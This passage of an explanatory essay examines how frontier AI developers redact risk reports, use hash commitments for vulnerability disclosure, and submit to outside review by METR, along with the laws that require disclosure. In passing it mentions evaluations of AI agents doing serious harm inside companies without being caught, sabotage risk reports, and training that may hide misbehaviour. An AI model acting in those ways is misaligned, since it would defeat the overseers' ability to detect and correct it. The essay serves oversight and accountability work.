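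Anthropic has the most explicit rules. Its current policy lets it redact a risk report for reasons that include complying with the law or a contract, protecting intellectual property, keeping dangerous information from the public, and protecting someone's privacy. The company says it will aim to minimize redactions, disclose that each one exists, and try to give a brief reason, which it warns will often be "very high-level".

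The earlier rule for commercial secrets was stricter. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* removed commercially sensitive text only where no matching public benefit justified revealing it, and the company's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 used nearly the same words. The current policy's entry on intellectual property does not include this test. Anthropic asks outside reviewers to judge whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance, but only after the redactions are made, and it requires a full outside review only in certain cases.

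The policy has a good test of whether redactions have gone too far. It calls a report "significantly redacted" if a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. Removing a single number could therefore fail the test even if removing a hundred recipes would not. Insiders (the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the company's trust) apply the test, but at least 200 employees see the full report and can object if they think the public version is misleading.

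Readers learn more from some marked redactions than from others. The contents page of Anthropic's February risk report lists "[Appendix redacted]" between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of model weights, so readers know that an appendix is missing but not what it is about. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions that its evaluators had seen five passages missing from the public text, which gives readers some sense of how much was withheld. In the August report, according to The Next Web, Anthropic redacted one incident in full and also published its own model's criticism of that choice. Publishing the criticism was candid, but it doesn't help readers who don't know what happened.

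Openness has been declining across the industry. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Part of the drop comes from new criteria and newly added companies, including DeepSeek and xAI. But scores also fell for some companies included in both 2024 and 2025. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14 and Anthropic 5, based on either the companies' own reports or what the researchers could find in public.

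The index's findings on risk tests are more relevant to a threat model than most of its content, which concerns matters such as training data and energy use. Wan and colleagues report that companies usually publish the results of such tests but say too little about their methods for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. If the answers were in the training data, a high score may overstate a model's ability, and readers cannot correct for it. Little of the missing information about methods and overlap would help an attacker.

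The spread of scores also suggests companies have more choice than they sometimes imply. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, whose customers may demand more documentation. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored in the middle. The researchers suspect these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have little to gain from a very good one.

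STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, addresses missing methods in reports on tests of chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society, and they provide a three-page template. A developer following the standard explains which threat a test relates to, how the testers built and graded it, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities, how people scored on the same test, and how the results affected the developer's conclusions. Developers can report nearly all of this without publishing a dangerous question. For example, a developer could say that specialists wrote 200 questions, that the model answered 60 percent correctly, and that experts without the model managed 45 percent, which would give readers enough to start questioning its interpretation. A company could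 follow every item and still have tested the wrong step of the scenario, because the standard improves only how a test is reported.

### Committing to a secret without revealing it

Sometimes a developer has evidence that it can't publish yet. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it had to justify a restricted release by citing software flaws, over 99 percent of which were still unpatched. Describing the flaws would have helped attackers, but if Anthropic had said nothing about them, it would have been asking for trust, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead gives cryptographic commitments to fifteen documents about flaws and attacks that Anthropic couldn't yet describe.

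A commitment uses a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Anthropic's researchers used one called SHA-3. Changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different string. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file, so publishing the string doesn't reveal the file's contents. Nobody can feasibly produce two different files with the same string either, so the company can't substitute a better document later. When the company releases the file, anyone can run the calculation and check that the result matches the published string.

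If the strings match, the company had that exact file when it published the string. Until the file is released, the string establishes little, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files "could be empty". A match also doesn't show that the flaw is serious, that a model found it without help, or that nobody else had found it first. Readers have to judge those claims from the document.

Anthropic has since turned the idea into a public ledger of software flaws, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November. An entry shows only a string and a date until Anthropic reports the flaw to the software's maintainers. It then also shows the flaw's apparent severity, and the software's name is added when the agreed period for fixing the flaw ends. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that each string covers a full record, including the description, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the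 severity ratings at the time.

The ledger also guards against selective reporting. With single commitments, a company could publish a thousand strings, see which claims turned out well, and reveal only those. Anthropic says it never removes a string and marks the ones it has withdrawn, so outsiders can count the failures. But they can't learn what the failures were, because an entry that Anthropic withdraws before the reveal shows only its string and date. The number of strings also doesn't equal the number of flaws. In November the company lowered three of its totals, mainly because it found that many reports were duplicates.

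Anthropic takes the dates from its own records, and a date can be earlier than the day Anthropic calculated or listed the string. Anyone who wants proof of timing therefore needs an independent copy of the page from that day.

A commitment doesn't force anyone to reveal anything. About three weeks after the ledger opened, Garrity, of the security firm VulnCheck, counted ten flaws still hidden after Anthropic's 90-day limit, with 168 more due within a month (*Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). He also pointed out that the disclosure policy gives conflicting deadlines and that the ledger was missing the one flaw Anthropic had named in its original announcement, though that flaw has since been added. For some entries, a patch seemed to predate the report, so the maintainers may have found the problem themselves.

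Developers could use the same method for threat models. A developer that wants to keep its decision rule private during testing could commit to the rule beforehand and reveal it with the results, which would show that it hadn't moved the limit to suit the score. It would need to add random characters to the file, because if the only secret is a whole-number percentage between 0 and 100, anyone can hash all 101 possible versions and see which one matches. A developer could also publish the hash of its unredacted risk report on release day. An investigator who obtained the report years later could then confirm that nobody had edited it since.

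### What the law requires

All of this was voluntary until California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as meant to produce evidence for future policy by letting companies design their own ways of managing risk, having them disclose the evidence behind these, and giving public bodies the power to check. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws. In Europe, developers can show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models by signing a voluntary Code of Practice.

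| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | The AI Act's duties have applied since 2 August 2025; the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
| What the developer publishes | A safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risk | Much the same as in California | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
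| What only officials receive | Summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months; critical safety incidents, within 15 days | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | The full framework and model reports; serious incidents |
| What the developer may leave out of the public version | Trade secrets, and details whose release would harm its cybersecurity, public safety or national security or break another law | Much the same as in California | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |

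The main duties in California fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with over 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. These developers must state in their reports how far outside evaluators were involved. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours. Developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a redaction could break the law if it made the remaining text falsely reassuring.

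SB 53 treats redactions much as Anthropic's policy does. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and must keep the full text for five years. Keeping the text gives the company a reason to remove only what it can defend, because an investigator could read the missing passages later.

The European approach gives officials more information and the public less. A developer that has signed the code sends its complete analysis to the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising such models, but only has to publish a summary, and in some cases not even that. A summary is a poor substitute for a redacted document, even if it contains as many words, because it doesn't show readers where the developer left something out.

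None of these rules specifies exactly how much detail a developer must give. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in safety frameworks among the choices California still has to make in implementing its law. A company could probably comply with a document that names its thresholds and describes its tests in general terms, and SaferAI's scores suggest that many would. The law therefore sets a minimum, and the case for publishing more has to rest on what outsiders could do with the extra detail.

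### Sorting the parts of a threat model

The table below illustrates how a developer might divide the seven parts of a release threat model. It assumes a hosted model and a severe misuse such as a weapons scenario. "Reviewers" are outsiders who have agreed to keep what they read confidential. The developer should move material towards the public column as flaws get fixed and secrets go out of date.

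| Part | Public | Reviewers only | Internal | Reason for the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Model version, form of release, harms covered and left out | Unreleased models that affect the conclusion | Product plans that don't affect the risk | Readers can't interpret a rating without its scope, and the scope teaches attackers nothing |
| Actors | Skill, money, time and number of people assumed | Evidence from past investigations | Names of suspects and informants | A profile is harmless, but the sources behind it may involve private people or live cases |
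| Scenarios | The order of the main steps and which of them the model affects | Why experts consider one step the hardest | Technical instructions, unless a reviewer needs them to check a claim | Information hazard |
| Added risk | Baseline, estimate with its range, test methods and scores | Test questions and samples of the model's answers | The most dangerous answers, with access for a few cleared specialists | Scores let the public check the argument, while questions and answers could instruct an attacker or spoil the test |
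| Safeguards | What each one should stop, its measured failure rate and the share of traffic it covers | Unfixed gaps and the methods that got past the filter | Passwords, keys and detailed network plans | Attackers could use a gap until the developer closes it |
| Decision rule | Risk tolerance, required safeguards, the person who decides and the decision | Commercial forecasts that influenced the decision | Legal advice | The public bears the risk and should know the limit; forecasts are trade secrets |
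| Uncertainties | Weak evidence, disagreements among experts and findings that would reverse the decision | Doubts that would reveal an unfixed weakness | Staff members' names, if they want to stay anonymous | Hiding doubt makes the estimate look firmer than it is |

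## Letting outsiders check what is not published

Suppose the invoice developer keeps its note about the unfiltered route secret until it has closed the route, but meanwhile publishes a denial rate of 90 percent, which is accurate for the filter but not for the whole release. A reviewer who had read the note in confidence could tell the public that the rate overstates the protection, without saying how to get around the filter. Even that would tell a careful fraudster that a gap exists somewhere. Readers still couldn't examine the evidence, but they would no longer depend entirely on the company that profits from the release.

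Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives much the same reason for giving outsiders access. The company wants to answer publicly for its decisions, but thinks some of its safety information would help malicious actors and other parts, such as details of computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions about the risks. Anthropic works with METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face in October.

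### What the agreement has to settle

How much a favourable review shows depends on what the reviewer had access to. A reviewer who reads only the risk report can check whether its argument is consistent. In the invoice case, that reviewer would find nothing wrong, because the arithmetic is correct for a filter that checks every request. To discover that some requests bypass the filter, the reviewer would need traffic records or permission to send test requests by every route. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a remark by Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's later report on GPT-2 and is now policy chief at Hugging Face, that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

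Few reviewers have the expertise for every threat model. METR studies whether developers could lose control of their models, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes three investigations inside a company. The first covers past incidents and whether training may hide evidence of worse misbehaviour. The second examines whether the company's AI agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and the third measures how much AI speeds up the company's research. A developer worried about weapons or fraud needs other reviewers, such as the biosecurity specialists at SecureBio.

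Reviewers also need employees who feel free to answer their questions. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said they broke its policies on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak says the company told him the problem was the manner of communicating with METR.

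Payment is simpler to settle. METR is funded mainly by donations, refuses any that come from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, and takes no payment from companies for its assessments. The companies give it access to models and large numbers of free tokens, the units of text by which they normally charge for use. METR therefore still depends on them somewhat, because an evaluator can't do this kind of work without access.

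The agreement must also specify whether the developer can veto publication of the review. Suppose half of all risk reports are sound, and a reviewer endorses 90 percent of the sound ones and, by mistake, 20 percent of the unsound ones. A reader who sees an endorsement can be 82 percent confident that the report is sound. If the developer commissions only one review, a veto can keep a critical review from the public but doesn't change that figure, because the developer would publish an endorsement either way.

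An endorsement is weaker evidence if the developer can commission several reviews and choose which to publish. Suppose it commissions three without announcing them, from reviewers who make their mistakes independently, and publishes one that endorses the report. An unsound report now gets an endorsement 49 percent of the time (1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup>), and the reader's confidence in an endorsed report should fall to 67 percent. Announcing every review when it begins would prevent this, because outsiders could then ask what happened to any that were not published.

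Redaction gives a developer less control than a veto, provided that readers are told about it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. These terms are part of an approach to transparency that METR published in mid-October.

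METR had used a similar statement in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that examined the danger of AI agents misbehaving inside those companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, no company removed information important to the conclusions. Such a statement helps readers a lot, because without it they would have to wonder about every gap in the argument.

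### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports under quite different conditions. For its March 2026 review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version. Its reviewers also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal critique of the report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of their questions.

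In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. The reviewers again had METR's copy of the five passages. They also had a confidential supplement, which included an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for faster research, and the questions from a survey of how its staff use the models.

The reviewers agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but they didn't think Anthropic had shown it. They would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if they had relied only on its evidence. They agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field of research.

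Anthropic had relied on the staff survey, but METR thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", a mistake that readers of the public report would have had little chance of catching.

METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI could do all of it. By autumn, such partial acceleration was the main thing people wanted to know about Anthropic's research.

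METR published two versions of the May review. The original assesses the report as METR first received it, and the updated one accounts for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommends the original. Other reviewers should do the same, because a review published only after the developer has fixed its mistakes makes the developer's first attempt look better than it was.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much less information for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published on 20 October. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions.

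Nothing is missing from the October review, but the reviewers had no independent way to find a false statement in the report they were reviewing. In February, Anthropic had wrongly assumed that its biological filters covered everyone outside the company. A reviewer who had only that report would have repeated the mistake.

METR investigated much more deeply for its 5 November review, which covered automated research in the August report. It had the private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. Based on these, it judged that the risk was low but that Anthropic's early warning threshold had plausibly been crossed. Anthropic had the right to redact this review too, and METR writes that the review describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

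### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The wider access proved useful when METR compared the private and public versions of the August report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version added Anthropic's central estimate, which was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate the research speedup implied by one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and got 1.97. METR thought readers would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two".

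Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier pace of progress, so readers needed to know how close the company was to it. Speedups of 1.3 times and 1.97 times are both "not yet" at the threshold, but only the second is close to it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic can fairly reply that its public wording matched its best guess.

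No reader could have discovered this from the public report alone, but readers had to wait to learn it. Anthropic published its report on 14 August, and METR's comparison appeared twelve weeks later, nearly four months after the cutoff date for the report's evidence. A developer that wants a review to inform a release has to give the reviewer access well before the launch.

### How METR measured the acceleration of research

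Alongside the November review, METR published its own assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was moving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay for the work but supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

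*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026, writing as thezvi), quotes METR's list of the unusual access it had, which included several measures of training, the scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. However, Brinsa notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. METR therefore analysed scores that Anthropic had recorded rather than measuring them itself.

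METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The calculation compares how fast the scores of successive models rose up to October 2025 with how fast they rose afterwards. Bot Mutiny reports that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which means Anthropic had made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year.

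A ratio like this depends as much on the old slope as on the new one. Suppose scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 19, which gives a ratio of 1.9. If better measurement showed that the old rate was really 13, the ratio would fall to about 1.5 with no change in the recent models. METR took this possibility seriously. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

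The confidence interval also omits some sources of uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not uncertainty from the choice of models. Under other reasonable assumptions, such as a different spread of task difficulty, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

METR weighed this alongside its other evidence and concluded, though not unanimously, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that it may overstate progress on messier work.

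It is harder to say how much of this is due to AI. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, but that other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the best internal model sped them up about twelve times on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which was sensible because a researcher who writes code twelve times faster still has to wait just as long for a training run to finish.

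### What a reader can still check

METR confirms on its own page that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" in the assessment, though METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that might speed up its competitors. METR adds that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what it agreed to withhold. It provides a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

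Sam McCandlish, who co-founded Anthropic and is its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions on X. According to Brinsa, McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

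The explanation is partly about safety, since helping competitors go faster could itself raise the risk. But it also suits Anthropic's business, and nobody outside the company can tell how many of the redactions it justifies.

The missing evidence affects METR's conclusions unevenly.

| METR's conclusion | What a reader can check | What a reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | The method, the alternative estimates and a chart that includes unreleased models | Anthropic's scores for models that nobody outside has tested |
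| AI caused most of the acceleration | METR's reasoning in outline and some of what staff said | How METR weighed the rival explanations, partly with redacted evidence |
| No bottleneck is about to slow progress down | Very little | METR's reading of an analysis that Anthropic redacted |
| The models of mid-July may have crossed the early warning threshold | The wording of the threshold, against the estimates | Figures in the private version of the August report |

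Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Adding the internal models to the chart makes that argument untenable. He also thinks METR is implying that the redacted material contains a stronger case. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together.

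The public version was enough for Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, to conclude from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, which requires progress at twice its earlier pace with AI as a plausible cause. She works at METR but took no part in the project and hadn't seen the unredacted report. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and four days after her post it told them that it had.

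Cotra's conclusion depends on how one reads the policy. If progress doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its old rate, which a strict reader could say falls short of doubling. Her conclusion holds if the policy requires only that the pace has doubled and that AI is plausibly the main reason. Because METR published both numbers, people can debate this without seeing anything confidential.

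Someone with legal power would have to check the rest. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thinks getting the report was worth accepting them. He suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

### Whether METR is independent enough

In September Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic announced in October that it had started doing this with METR. According to the Japanese press report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the team of six can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can still require the team to redact certain sensitive findings.

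Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant in that position would probably have to step aside, since the profession generally treats having lived with or dated the people being audited as a conflict of interest. He also thinks METR has too few staff. His main objection is that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

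The November findings are evidence that METR doesn't go easy on Anthropic. METR said publicly that Anthropic's report had understated the acceleration, in a month when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. But the findings don't resolve the objection about authority, because Anthropic agreed to this arrangement and could end it, perhaps after a more unfavorable finding.

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. But METR's team works in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's computers, with access that Anthropic grants. Evaluators probably can't see the evidence without some operational dependence. This dependence would matter less if several organisations had such access, because if a company expelled a critical one, the others would still be assessing it.

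METR doesn't claim to be an auditor, and after a review in 2025 it acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have withstood a developer trying to game them. That weakness is most serious where a reviewer takes the developer's records as given. A few surprise checks would help, such as choosing some benchmark scores at random and watching the developer's staff reproduce them.

### The White House Accord's auditors

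More companies will soon need outside reviewers. According to Anthropic's summary, developers that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to partner with independent auditors or evaluators. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

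The order of those dates is awkward because auditors normally check a company against a standard, and for at least the first month these auditors will have only each company's own policies to check against. Cotra finds companies' safety claims too vague to verify, and worries that talking about auditing puts "the cart before the horse" when nobody has settled how to measure the risk.

"Hire" also suggests that the companies will pay. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but the law defines who counts as an independent financial auditor. Until something similar exists for AI, readers should check whether each audit states what the auditor saw, who paid, and who could change the text, as METR does for its own reviews.

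### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

A review protects people only if the developer acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, looked for public signs that companies respond to evaluations. It collected 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, and identified 1,120 separate findings. Of these, 211 were test results that showed a possible safety hazard in a particular model or developer, based on what developers' own safety frameworks treat as hazards.

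The researchers classed 179 findings as significant risks. For 154 of those, or 86 percent, they found no specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 hazards, and only one case involved binding action.

Companies may have acted on some of the 86 percent of warnings with no counted response. The researchers counted a response only if the company had documented it publicly and credited the evaluation that prompted it. They would not have counted a fix that a company kept private or announced without naming the evaluator, so the 25 documented responses are a minimum. But outsiders can't tell a private fix from no fix, so they can't use the evaluation to judge whether the released model is safer.

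Casper and his colleagues compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. A developer could write most of these procedures into its agreement with a reviewer now. In the invoice case, the reviewer reports the unfiltered route in confidence, and the developer has thirty days to close it or explain in writing why it hasn't. The reviewer then sends test requests by that route again. Once the filter stops them, both can publish the finding, the repair and the result of the new test.
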